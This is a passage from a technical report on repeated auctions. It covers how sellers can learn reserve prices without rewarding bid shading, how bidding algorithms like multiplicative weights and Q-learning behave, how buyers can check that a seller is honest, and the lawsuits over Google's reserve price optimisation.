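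*Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) also uses differential privacy, for a seller whose buyers come from populations with different value distributions. The seller keeps a differentially private estimate of each distribution and runs Myerson's optimal auction on these estimates. If no buyer takes part in more than k rounds and values are at most h, a buyer whose rivals bid truthfully can gain at most about 2khη by misreporting. For items worth up to $1, with k = 100 and η = 0.0001, that is two cents in total. If everyone bids truthfully, the seller's shortfall per round over T rounds shrinks like 1/√T + 1/(Tη), so a smaller η makes misreporting less profitable but slows learning.

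A buyer might misreport by a large amount even to gain two cents. A second mechanism from Abernethy and colleagues therefore adds rounds with a strictly truthful auction, which gives another square-root bound on how far buyers shade their bids. They have to assume that the distribution of bids changes little from one round to the next. The seller's loss does not vanish with more rounds. For a single item worth up to 1, it includes a term (12kη)^(1/3), the same cube root as in the uniform example. This term is about 2% when kη is about one millionth. Other terms in the loss grow as η shrinks, so the seller cannot make η arbitrarily small.

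### Exact truthfulness when values lie on a grid

If values can be any number, a buyer loses almost nothing from a tiny misreport, and some misreporting is unavoidable. Huh and Kandasamy (2024) avoid this by assuming that values come in steps, so that even the smallest misreport loses the buyer at least a fixed amount. With probability λ the seller runs a strictly truthful auction, and otherwise uses a price recommended by a private learning algorithm. If λ times the smallest loss from misreporting in the truthful auction exceeds the most a buyer could gain by influencing later prices, truthful bidding is an exact equilibrium.

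Suppose values are multiples of 10 cents up to $1, and in the truthful auction the seller draws a price from the 21 multiples of 5 cents between 0 and $1, each equally likely. A buyer who values the item at 50 cents and bids 40 misses a 5-cent gain if the price is 45 cents. This costs her about 0.24 cents on average, and every other misreport costs at least as much. With λ = 0.05, her expected penalty is at least about 0.012 cents.

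In the other 95% of rounds, the seller uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. It chooses each candidate price with a probability proportional to e^(η·R), where R is the revenue that price would have earned so far. One bid changes R only slightly, so each choice is differentially private if η is small. The whole sequence need not be private, because the proof works backwards from the last round in which a buyer misreports. All bids after that round are truthful, so her misreport can affect later rounds only through the seller's random choices, whose probabilities hardly change. She would do better to correct that bid, and then the misreport before it, until none remain.

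The argument holds even if buyers see all past bids, a case Huang, Liu and Wang have to rule out. It also applies to choices that involve no payments, such as where a city should place its mobile clinics. But with H = 100 in the example above, η can be at most about 0.00000007. If one price has earned a cent a round more than another, the seller is only 0.07% more likely to choose the better price after a million rounds, and about nine times as likely after three billion.

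### What the seller has to know

The table compares how the seller's total loss grows with the number of rounds T when the buyers' patience is fixed, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Buyers' values | Loss over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Drutsa | The same in every round | log log T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues, noise distribution known | Item features plus noise | (log T)² |
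| Golrezaei and colleagues, scale of noise unknown | Item features plus noise | √T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues, noise distribution changes | Item features plus noise | T^(2/3), against a cautious benchmark |
| Huh and Kandasamy (2024) | Any sequence, in steps | √T |
| Huang, Liu and Wang | Any sequence | T^(3/4) |
| Huh and Kandasamy (2025) | Any sequence, with item features | √T, plus a fixed small share of T |

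Losses grow slowest for sellers who already know a lot about the buyers' values. For other sellers, the constants may matter more than the growth rate, and a simple plan with one long delay can do well. Suppose a single buyer has uniform values and β = 0.99 over a million rounds. The seller offers a price of 0.3 for the first 12,000 rounds, except that 5% of the first 10,000 have random prices. He then computes the best price from the bids in those 10,000 rounds and keeps it for the remaining rounds.

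No bid affects the seller's prices until at least 2,000 rounds after it is made. G is therefore at most 100 × 0.99^2000, or about 0.0000002, and a misreport of more than 0.003 is never profitable. The starting price costs the seller about 480 compared with a price of 1/2, the random prices about 20, errors from the limited sample about 200, and shading at most about 1,350. These losses add up to 0.8% of the 250,000 he would earn if he knew the distribution.

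The result depends heavily on β. If β is actually 0.999, the same delay leaves G at 135, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Waiting 30,000 rounds instead of 2,000 makes the bound useful again and costs only another 0.45% of revenue, so a seller who is unsure of β should wait much longer than his best estimate of it suggests. But no delay works against a buyer who does not discount at all. If she bids 0.01 in the first 10,000 rounds, she gives up about 2,500 and then gains about 360,000 from a price of 0.01 in the remaining rounds. The seller should set such a buyer's price without using her bids.

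## Selling to bidders that are learning algorithms

The buyers in the earlier sections work out their bids from the rules of the auction, but advertisers who take part in thousands of auctions a day often leave this to software. The advertiser enters what a click or an ad view is worth to her, and the software adjusts its bids based on what earlier bids earned. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos found in 2015 that advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing were consistent with this kind of learning. Such software has to learn from results that truthful bidding is weakly dominant, and a second-price auction may not give it enough results to do so.

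### How the software learns

A bidder's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single bid in every round, against the same rival bids. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

Many no-regret algorithms are also mean-based. They keep a running total of what each bid would have earned so far, and rarely use a bid whose total is far below another bid's. More exactly, if a bid's total is lower than another's by more than δT, the algorithm uses it with probability at most δ, and δ shrinks to zero as T grows.

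The best-known mean-based algorithm is the multiplicative-weights update, which is the Hedge rule from the previous section applied to bids instead of prices. Each bid's weight starts at 1, and after each round the software multiplies it by e^(η·u), where u is what the bidder would have earned with that bid in that round and η is the learning rate.

Suppose two such programs bid for users with values of $10 and $5. The stronger bidder can bid $2, $4, $6, $8 or $10, and the weaker can bid $1, $3 or $5, so they never tie. Both have a learning rate of 0.2 per dollar.

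| Round | Stronger bids | Weaker bids | Chance that the stronger next bids below $5 | Chance that the weaker next bids $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 40% | 33% |
| 1 | $2 | $3 | 29% | 39% |
| 2 | $4 | $5 | 13% | 44% |
| 3 | $8 | $5 | 5% | 44% |
| 4 | $6 | $5 | 2% | 44% |

In round 1, the weaker bidder would have earned $3 with a bid of $3 or $5, so the weights on both bids rise to e^0.6, or 1.82. In round 2, only the $5 bid beats the rival's $4. It earns $1, so its weight rises to 2.23. In rounds 3 and 4, every bid the weaker bidder could make loses, so the weights don't change.

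### Why the weaker bidder stays below its value

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, prove that, in general, when two multiplicative-weights programs with fixed, unequal values compete in a long series of second-price auctions, the one with the higher value soon wins every time. Its bids end up spread evenly between the rival's value and its own, because all bids in that range win at the same price and their weights grow equally. The other program's bids stay spread over the whole range from zero to its value.

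The proof starts from the weaker bidder's truthful bid. This bid never earns less than any other, so its weight never falls below another bid's, and the weaker bidder keeps using it in a fixed share of rounds. In each of those rounds, the stronger bidder's low bids lose and its high bids win at a profit. Its chance of bidding low therefore shrinks geometrically, and it bids low only about 1/η times in total, up to a constant factor, where η is the learning rate. The weaker bidder's weights change only when the stronger bidder bids low, and each time their logarithms change by an amount of order η. The total change is therefore bounded, however small η is and however long the series.

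In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the stronger bidder paid about 0.27 on average, 46% less than the 0.5 the seller would have earned from truthful bids. A rough calculation for small learning rates gives the same price. The weaker bidder ends up less than twice as likely to bid 0.5 as to bid 0.

Neither bidder could do better against the other's final bids, so this is one of the many untruthful equilibria of the second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan did not let their programs bid above value, so it is not an equilibrium in which a buyer deters rivals by overbidding. They found similar results with another standard algorithm and in auctions for several advertising slots. They expect a smaller loss in practice, where many advertisers compete and values vary, but say it is far from clear that the loss is small.

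### Giving the software a false value

Suppose one user values the item at 0.4, and her rival values it at 0.5 and enters that value into his bidding software. If she also enters her true value, her software always loses and she earns nothing. If she enters 1 instead, her software wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, so she earns about 0.13 a round.

This is consistent with the one-round proof, because that proof takes the rival's bid as given, while here the rival's software responds to past bids. Her high bids keep it from learning to bid 0.5. Entering a still higher value helps her more, because her software then makes fewer low bids at the start and the rival's bids stay closer to an even spread.

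The price settles near half the value that the losing user entered, so a user gains by exaggerating as long as her rival has entered less than roughly twice the user's own true value. In the equilibria of the resulting game between users, one enters the highest value she can and the other enters almost any value that loses. Kolumbus and Nisan find many such equilibria and no natural way to choose among them, so they cannot predict the seller's revenue.

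In first-price auctions, by contrast, they prove that if the bids of two mean-based programs settle down, the bidder with the higher value wins almost always and pays about the other's value. Users then have no reason to enter false values. The result does not extend to first-price auctions for two advertising slots, one with half as many clicks as the other. If both users have a value of 1, one does best to enter as high a value as possible and the other to enter about 0.54. The seller then collects 11% of the value the auction creates, compared with 31% if both enter 1.

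A companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), finds that users generally have reasons to enter false parameters in other repeated games.

### When the weaker bidder learns faster

Aggarwal and colleagues extend the result to every truthful auction in which the bids alone decide the winner, provided that the winner makes a profit when both bid truthfully. They also show that the result depends on the bidders' learning rates. The stronger bidder takes about 1/η rounds to stop bidding low, where η is its learning rate. In that time, the logarithms of the weaker bidder's weights change by roughly the ratio of its learning rate to the stronger bidder's. If this ratio stays bounded as T grows, the weaker bidder keeps bidding below its value. If the ratio grows without limit, the weaker bidder learns to bid truthfully, at least in second-price auctions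 and others with a similar structure.

In the example with values of $10 and $5, if the weaker bidder's learning rate had been 2 instead of 0.2, its chance of bidding $5 after the same two rounds would have been 88% instead of 44%. But a seller does not control the learning rates. If the programs' makers choose them before anyone knows who will have the higher value, the weaker bidder learns more slowly than its rival, or equally fast, at least half the time.

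Reserve prices do not make up the loss. When two users draw their values independently from a uniform distribution and keep them in every round, a second-price auction with any useful reserve earns less from learning bidders than from truthful ones, and the gap per round does not shrink as the number of rounds T grows.

### Why zero reserves do not help

Under the self-excluding mechanism, the seller sets the weaker bidder's reserve from the stronger bidder's recorded bids. Once those bids are spread evenly over $6, $8 and $10, the reserve is $6. In a zero-reserve round, the weaker bidder still has to beat a rival bid of at least $6. Every bid it can make loses with or without the reserve, so it learns nothing from zero-reserve rounds, however often the seller holds them.

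The weaker bidder's low bids also lower the reserve that the seller learns for the stronger one. If the weaker bidder always bid $5, the stronger bidder's reserve would be $5. With the bid frequencies in the table, a price of $3 would have earned $2.41 a round on the weaker bidder's bids and a price of $5 only $2.20, so the reserve is $3. The stronger bidder then pays $3.88 on average instead of $5.

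The weaker bidder does learn from random-price rounds, because the rival's bid doesn't affect them. If 1% of rounds have a random price between $0 and $10, bidding $3 instead of $5 costs the weaker bidder an average of 0.1 cents per round, and bidding $1 costs it 0.4 cents. At a learning rate of 0.2 per dollar, its chance of bidding $5 rises from 44% to about 90% after 10,000 rounds and 98% after 20,000.

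The same reasoning applies to every strictly truthful auction. Let m be the least a bidder can lose per round by misreporting. After δT/m rounds, every untruthful bid would have earned at least δT less in total than the truthful one, so a mean-based bidder will hardly ever use it again. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that any number of mean-based bidders converge to truthful bids in this way, whatever their learning rates.

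This also removes almost all the gain from entering a false value, because each program ends up bidding the value its user entered, whatever the others do. The user with a value of 0.4 who enters 1 now wins at a price of about 0.5 and loses about 0.1 a round.

### One fixed auction or a single switch

Strictly truthful auctions reduce revenue, so Aggarwal and colleagues ask how small the seller's total loss can be over T rounds, compared with a second-price auction in which both bidders are truthful from the start.

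Suppose first that the seller must use the same auction throughout, and that a share q of its rounds are strictly truthful. A multiplicative-weights program with the usual learning rate, about 1/√T, then takes on the order of √T/q rounds to learn. The strictly truthful rounds cost the seller on the order of qT in total. The combined loss, √T/q + qT, is smallest when q is about T^(−1/4), which makes it of order T^(3/4). Provably, no single truthful auction can do better.

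The seller loses much less by running only the strictly truthful auction for about the first √T rounds and then switching permanently to the second-price auction. The bidders remain truthful after the switch because a truthful bid never earns less than another bid in a second-price auction, so it keeps its lead in total earnings. The loss is of order √T. No schedule of truthful auctions can improve on that order, because the programs need about √T rounds to change their bids much in any such auction.

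| Rounds | Loss with one fixed auction, T^(3/4) | Loss with one switch, √T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The seller has to fix the date of the switch in advance, so that the bids cannot affect it.

The table omits large constants. In a random-price round with two bidders whose values run up to $1 in steps of 10 cents, a misreport costs the bidder at least a quarter of a cent on average. With a million rounds, δT is about 1,000, so the proof requires roughly 400,000 random-price rounds. With steps of one cent, it requires about 40 million, so the guarantee does not apply to a series of a million rounds.

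The seller can gain by switching to second-price auctions before the bidders are exactly truthful. After t random-price rounds, a program with value v gives a bid of b a weight proportional to about e^(−ηt(v − b)²/4). Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, bids are in steps of 0.01, and η is 0.0021, the usual choice for a million rounds. After 200,000 random-price rounds, the weaker bidder's average bid is about 0.05 below its value. If the seller switches then, he loses about 18% of the 500,000 that truthful bidders would have paid over the million rounds, compared with 46% if he had used second-price auctions throughout.

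All these figures assume that users' values stay the same for the whole series. Aggarwal and colleagues justify this by noting that advertisers' values may hold for a day or a week, while several auctions take place every second. A user who enters a new value may restart the program's learning, and the seller would then need another set of random-price rounds. The figures also assume that each program sees after every round what each possible bid would have earned. Programs that see only the result of their own bid can also learn to bid truthfully, but more slowly.

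### Values that change from round to round

If values vary enough, the seller may not need random prices. Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, study mean-based bidders who draw new values in every round and keep separate payoff totals for each possible value. They prove that these bidders learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions. Because a truthful rival's bids now vary, every misreport sometimes lowers a buyer's payoff, which gives her software the feedback it lacked when values were fixed.

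The theorem also assumes that all programs first bid at random for a long time, and that the highest rival value can fall on any step of the grid. For two bidders with ten equally likely values, the formula requires about 7.7 million random rounds to keep the chance of failure below 1%. The programs converged much faster in experiments by Feng and colleagues, who tested a simple rule that usually picks the bid with the best record and otherwise bids at random, and a neural network trained by deep Q-learning. Both learned to bid truthfully.

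For Aggarwal and colleagues, the main question is whether the ranking of the bidders changes between rounds. It can change in most of this report's examples, where two buyers draw uniform values in every round, so those are among the easier cases. A seller has more reason to worry about the runner-up's bids when the same advertiser wins day after day than when the winners alternate.

### Q-learning and first-price auctions

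Other learning algorithms can give the opposite ranking of the two auction formats. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that both value every item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each bidder uses Q-learning, which estimates the current and future profit from each possible bid. After each auction, the bidder updates only the estimate for the bid it made. The new estimate is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the sum of the round's profit and 0.99 times the bidder's highest current estimate. The bidder usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

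In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the seller earned an average of 0.95, the highest possible bid, with the second-price auction and 0.24 with the first-price auction. In a first-price auction, a program that outbids its rival earns more by lowering its bid to one step above the rival's, so both bids gradually fall. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid does not affect its price, so the winner gains nothing by bidding less.

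This is consistent with Kolumbus and Nisan. Their weaker bidder could not profit from any bid once the stronger one always bid above the weaker one's value. With equal values, a program that keeps losing can always make a profit by bidding 0.95, which wins at least half the time, so it does get feedback that some bids are better than others.

The table compares average revenue per round in three settings.

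| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Revenue if all bid competitively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, fixed values of 1 and 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Mean-based, new uniform values each round | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Q-learning, both values fixed at 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The results in the last row depend on the details of the algorithm. When Banchio and Skrzypacz made the programs sometimes choose the lowest bid that looked nearly as good as the best one, bids were below the competitive level in second-price auctions too. When they gave the programs the rival's bid after each first-price auction, so that the programs could update their estimates for every possible bid at once, the bids became competitive. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also attributes the low first-price revenue to specific versions of Q-learning in which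 both bidders use the same algorithm.

### Software that a seller cannot exploit

Buyers who use mean-based software can also lose money to a seller who knows how it works. Braverman, Mao and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a seller can take all the value a mean-based buyer gets from the items. They also showed that the seller can earn more than Myerson's optimal auction would bring in just by changing the reserve price in first-price auctions.

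For example, a single buyer draws a new value in each round, uniform between 0 and 1, and her software keeps separate totals for each value. It can bid "high" or zero, and zero never wins. When it bids high, the seller gives her the item for free in the first half of the rounds and charges her $1 for it in the second half.

At a value of 0.6, a high bid gains 0.6 in each early round and loses 0.4 in each later one. Its total gain stays positive to the end, so the software keeps buying at a loss. At a value of 0.2, a high bid gains 0.2 in each early round and then loses 0.8 in each later one, so the software stops buying a quarter of the way through the second half. The seller earns an average of 0.347 a round over all values, 39% more than the 0.25 from the monopoly price. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude such schemes by assuming that the software never bids above its user's value.

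Two papers from 2026 show how to build software that resists this. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026), the algorithm chooses the share of the buyer's values at which it makes each bid, with higher bids for higher values, rather than keeping totals for each value. After each round, it calculates how the buyer's expected utility would change if each share were slightly larger, and feeds these rates of change to an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

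In the example, the software now adjusts only the share of values at which it bids high. While the item is free, this share rises towards 100%, but the last values added are close to zero, so buying at them earns almost no credit. When the price jumps to $1, the software soon uses up this small credit and stops buying. The seller has given away half the items and earns almost nothing on the rest.

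Zhao proves that if all bidders use software of this kind, the seller's average revenue can exceed the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This holds even if the seller changes the auction every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing. With multiplicative weights, the total excess is of order n√(T log K) for n bidders and K possible bids. For one bidder, 100 possible bids and a million rounds, that is about 2,100 in total, or 0.002 per round, ignoring constants.

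*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for one buyer in first-price auctions with a changing reserve. It also shows that no-regret learning alone is not enough to hold the seller to monopoly revenue. In one example, the buyer does better than any fixed bidding strategy would have done, but the seller still earns more per round than the monopoly price would bring, and the gap does not shrink.

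Zhao's method requires the buyer to know the distribution of her values. Cai and colleagues also cover a buyer who must estimate it from the values she has seen so far. An estimate that is too high could let the seller earn more than the true monopoly revenue, so their software shifts a little probability to a value of zero. This protection costs only an extra amount of order √(T log T), regardless of the number of possible bids.

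## Announcing the rules and testing whether buyers bid truthfully

Truthful bidding is a buyer's best response to a learning rule only if she knows the rule and believes that the seller follows it. A buyer who suspects that her bids will raise her later prices will shade her bids even if the seller never uses them that way, and the seller will then learn from shaded bids.

### What to announce and what to hide

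In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, the seller announces the formula before the first round. After that, each buyer sees only her own values, bids, purchases and payments, so she cannot check whether the seller followed the formula. In the earlier three-buyer example, A cannot tell whether her reserve of $5 came from the rival bids of $10, $6, $5 and $3.

The seller should announce:

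- the formula, including the length of the window, the treatment of ties and the reserve in the first round;
- whose bids set each buyer's reserve, and which accounts count as one buyer;
- the probability γ of a zero-reserve or random-price round, and the range of the random prices;
- any planned change, such as the date on which the seller starts to use the bids.

Telling buyers only that "past bids help to set minimum prices" is not enough for them to judge whether to bid truthfully, because it is true whether the seller pools all bids or excludes each buyer's own. In the two-buyer example, a buyer who cuts her bids by 10% gains 4.5 per 1,000 rounds if the seller pools all bids, but loses 2.2 if the seller excludes hers.

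The seller must keep the draw for special rounds secret until the bids are in, but can show the ordinary reserve beforehand. A buyer who sees a reserve of 0.5 and has a lower value still has a reason to bid truthfully, because the round may turn out to have no reserve. The seller must then display 0.5 in the zero-reserve rounds too, and explain that it does not apply in them.

Disclosing more after the round makes it harder for the seller to cheat but easier for buyers to collude. If the seller publishes every bid with its bidder's name, anyone can recompute the reserves, but two buyers who have agreed to bid low can also check that both are keeping the deal. The seller can avoid this by giving the full record to an independent auditor instead. The auditor halves one buyer's past bids and recomputes her reserve, which should not change under the self-excluding mechanism.

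### Checking the random draws

Buyers can check the draws themselves if the seller commits to them in advance. Each morning she chooses a long random number, the key, and publishes its fingerprint, computed with a standard hash function. Nobody can recover the key from the fingerprint, and she cannot find another key with the same fingerprint. A public source outside her control then issues a second random number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's "randomness beacon", for example, issues one every minute.

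For each round, the seller feeds the key, the public number and the round's serial number into the hash function and reads the output as a number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.01, the round has zero reserves. In the evening she publishes the key so that every buyer can recompute the day's draws.

The public number stops the seller from choosing a key that gives her the draws she wants. With 10,000 rounds a day and γ = 0.01, she should hold about 100 zero-reserve rounds a day. If the key alone decided the draws, she could try a million keys and pick one that gives fewer than 60. The secret key is also needed because buyers could compute the draws before bidding if they depended only on the public number.

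This procedure proves which rounds should have had zero reserves, but not that the winners of those rounds paid the right price. The winner owes the highest rival bid, which she knows only from the seller.

### The seller's own temptation

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study a seller who communicates privately with each bidder and may break the rules as long as no single bidder can detect it. They call an auction credible if such a seller does best by following the rules.

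A sealed-bid second-price auction is not credible, because the winner cannot detect a false second bid. If the bids are 0.9 and 0.7, the seller can charge 0.9 and claim a tie. In the two-buyer example with a reserve of 1/2, a seller who always does this to truthful buyers earns 7/12 a round instead of 5/12, which is 40% more.

Personal reserves give the seller another excuse. Instead of inventing a tie, she can claim that the monopoly price of the rivals' past bids was 0.89. Under the self-excluding mechanism, the winner is not supposed to see those bids either.

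The winner of a first-price auction pays her own bid, so she knows what she owes. Akbarpour and Li consider optimal auctions in which only winners pay and buyers' values come independently from the same distribution. They prove that the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round of sealed bids, and that the ascending auction is the only credible one in which truthful bidding is dominant. A seller therefore has to give up sealed bids, truthful bidding or credibility.

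The ascending auction is credible because a seller who pretends that a rival is still bidding risks losing the sale. If the runner-up drops out at 0.7, above the reserve of 1/2, the remaining buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 1. An honest seller collects 0.7. If she pretends that the runner-up is still bidding and pushes the price to 0.8, the buyer stays in with probability 2/3, and she earns 0.53 on average. In the sealed auction she ran no such risk, because she knew that the bid was 0.9.

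The argument holds only if the reserve is set correctly. If there is no reserve and the runner-up drops out at 0.2, a seller who pushes the price up to 0.5 earns 0.31 on average instead of 0.2. A seller whose learned reserve is too low therefore has a reason to cheat even in an ascending auction.

Online exchanges would find the ascending auction hard to use because they sell each ad view in a fraction of a second. They could ask every advertiser for a maximum and let a program bid up to that amount, but a seller who runs the program sees the maximums, so the auction is in effect a sealed-bid auction again.

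Akbarpour and Li's definition leaves out two restraints that real sellers face. First, buyers can compare what they bid and paid. If the winner paid 0.9 and the runner-up bid 0.7, the two of them can expose the false tie, and an agency that bids for both may notice it on its own. Second, a seller risks its reputation, which matters more the longer the series of auctions lasts. A seller can strengthen both restraints by letting an outside clearing house hold the bids, much as Vickrey proposed in 1961.

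### The dispute over Google's exchange

Texas and other states are suing Google over its advertising business, including its use of reserve price optimisation (RPO), the program behind the Justice Department's exhibit about advertisers who bid higher. Mi3's *Three ways 17 US states say Google fleeced billions* explains the allegation with an example. A newspaper sells an ad view with a minimum of $10, and Ford bids $15, Toyota $12 and Mazda $11. In an ordinary second-price auction, Ford pays $12. The states say that from 2015 Google set a separate minimum for each advertiser based on its past bids, such as $14.90 for Ford, $11.90 for Toyota and $10.90 for Mazda. Ford would then pay $14.90. The states also allege that Google did not tell publishers it was raising their minimums.

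If Ford's value is $15, its profit falls from $3 to 10 cents. If Ford knew the formula, it could bid $12.10 in every auction, bringing its minimum down to $12, and pay $12 again. Such a rule therefore earns its full extra revenue only while advertisers don't know about it and keep bidding their values, which is why the dispute over disclosure matters.

Google can point to its 2016 public announcement that the exchange would use historical data to update minimum prices as evidence of disclosure. But the announcement came a year after the practice allegedly began, and an advertiser could not learn from the phrase "historical data" that its own bids set its own minimum. Google's reported replies to the suit are more general. It argued that the states had no standing to sue, but Judge Sean Jordan rejected that argument in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Loses Bid to Dismiss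 Texas' Ad Market Antitrust Suit* (2025). After a later ruling, a spokesperson said the judge and jury would find that ad buyers and sellers have many choices and pick Google because its technology is simple and effective, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims*.

In 2022, the federal judge in New York who then had the case ruled that the states' complaint did not plausibly allege that RPO was anticompetitive. He allowed several of their other claims about the exchange to proceed. His ruling on RPO addressed whether the program, as the states described it, could have harmed competition, but did not settle how it worked or whether Google misled anyone.

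The states also rely on their own laws, including laws against deceptive trade practices. Koenig (2025), in *Texas Jury To Decide Google Ad Tech Liability, Not Damages*, reports that Judge Jordan left most of the state-law claims to a jury and would decide federal antitrust liability and any damages himself. The trial was due to start on 11 August 2025, but in July he postponed it until a final judgment in the Justice Department's separate case in Virginia, which he expected to affect the Texas one (Scarcella, *US judge delays Texas antitrust trial over Google digital ads*; MLex, 2025, *Google granted delayed trial in Texas adtech case*).

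In the Virginia case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. On 2 September 2026 she ordered Google to change how its auctions work but refused to break up the business. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) lists remedies that include a ban on "last look" for display advertising on the open web. Index Exchange, a rival that is suing Google, describes last look as opening the envelope with the winning bid and then bidding after everybody else. None of the listed remedies deals with minimums computed from an advertiser's past bids.

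On 6 October 2026, the DOJ and Google were still arguing over the wording of the final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Later that month, publishers in related New York suits opposed Google's request to pause a trial during its appeal (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). No jury had yet heard the Texas claims, and the states' account of RPO was still an allegation.

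Google's exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019. That removed the kind of overcharge the states describe, since a winner who pays her own bid can check the price. Google also promised publishers reports on all the bids for their ads. But buyers now have to bid below their values, and past bids are a poorer guide to those values. According to PPC Land, the change also stopped publishers from setting different minimums for different bidders, and the Virginia order restores that ability. Such personal reserves cannot make truthful bidding optimal in a first-price auction, whoever's bids the seller uses to set them.

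### Measuring incentives in live auctions

Advertisers can check a seller's claims about an auction without waiting for a court. In the doctoral thesis *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, Deng (2020) calls an auction verifiable if buyers can confirm those claims by taking part in it. Deng's tests check separately whether truthful bidding is best within each round and whether a buyer's past bids affect what she can expect to earn later.

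The quickest way for a buyer to detect a false second price is to check how often the price is close to her bid. Against one truthful rival with uniform values and no reserve, a true second price falls within 1% of the winner's bid in 1% of her wins. If the seller charges the winner her own bid in a tenth of sales, the share rises to about 11%. A hundred wins are usually enough to detect the difference. If Ford repeatedly paid $14.90 on bids of $15, it would notice the problem quickly.

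A buyer can also multiply her bids by 0.9 in a randomly chosen half of her auctions and compare her profits. In an honest second-price auction with the same rival, the cut lowers her average profit by 0.0017 a round. Her profit varies far more than that between rounds (the standard deviation is 0.24), so she needs about 300,000 auctions in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. If the seller reports the price to beat after every auction, the buyer can work out what both bids would have earned in the same round, and about 230 auctions are enough. The price to beat is therefore one of the most useful figures a seller can disclose, provided that buyers can check it.

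Neither version measures the effect on later reserves. If the buyer lowers her bids in only half of her auctions, the seller still computes one reserve from all her bids and applies it to both halves. To measure the effect, she needs two copies of the market with separate records, which usually requires the seller's cooperation. Under the rule that pools all bids, a 10% cut then earns her an extra 0.0045 a round, and detecting that gain takes roughly 15,000 rounds in each copy.

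The results are easier to compare as a single number, which is the idea behind *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility*. A simple version is

(earnings with all bids 1% lower − earnings with all bids 1% higher) / (2% of the value of the items she wins).

The table applies it to the two-buyer example, with a rival who bids truthfully. The reserve is 1/2, or starts at 1/2 if the seller learns it.

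| Rule | Gain per 1,000 rounds from a 1% cut | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, fixed reserve | −0.02 | 0 |
| Second-price, reserve from rivals' bids only | −0.02 | 0 |
| Second-price, but the winner secretly pays her own bid in 10% of sales | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Second-price, reserve from all bids pooled | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| First-price | 2.9 | 1 |

The measure is the share of sales in which the winner would have to pay her own bid to create the same incentive to shade. The pooled learning rule therefore tempts a buyer to shade about as much as a seller who cheats by charging winners their own bids in a fifth of sales, even though the seller using the pooled rule always charges the price set by the rules. Deng finds that a measure of this type moves steadily in one direction as the seller departs further from a plain second-price auction, whether by mixing in first-price sales or by learning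 reserves.

As with the check of a learning rule before use, a value of zero does not clear a rule completely.

### How people bid in the laboratory

People who do not understand a rule can bid untruthfully even if the rule passes every test of this kind. In laboratory auctions the experimenter sets each participant's value, so misreports are easy to see. In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) ran second-price auctions in which participants received new values each round. With five bidders, roughly two thirds of the bids were above the bidder's value and about a quarter equalled it.

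Bidders seldom get a signal that they are overbidding. A buyer with a value of $7 who bids $7.50 against four truthful rivals with values uniform between $0 and $10 loses money in only about 8% of rounds. In most other rounds she either loses the auction or wins at a profit, so she has no sign of her mistake.

Experience outside the laboratory does not seem to be enough to make people bid truthfully. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012), in *Behavior in Second-Price Auctions by Highly Experienced eBay Buyers and Sellers*, found that only about a fifth of their participants' bids matched their values, and that the rest were a mix of overbids and underbids.

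People bid closer to their true values in ascending auctions than in sealed second-price auctions. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) had groups of four compete for a money prize in one format or the other. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by about $8 on average in the sealed auctions and $3 in the ascending ones. In the next five rounds, the differences were about $5 and $2.

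Li's explanation is that a buyer in an ascending auction can find the right choice without case-by-case reasoning. While the price is below her value, she gets zero if she quits and never less than zero if she stays until the price reaches her value. In a sealed auction, she has to work through the cases of the one-round proof.

A random price does not remove the confusion. Cason and Plott concluded that the participants in their experiment with the $2 card fell into two groups. One understood the procedure and mostly chose well, while the other mistook it for a first-price auction and chose sensibly given that mistake.

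Mistakes like this can lower the reserve that a seller learns from bids. If a fifth of the recorded bids in the two-buyer example came from buyers who bid half their values because they thought they would pay their own bids, the learned reserve would fall from 0.5 to 0.42. With truthful buyers, the lower reserve would cost the seller about 1.5% of revenue, compared with 0.2% for the zero-reserve rounds at γ = 0.01.

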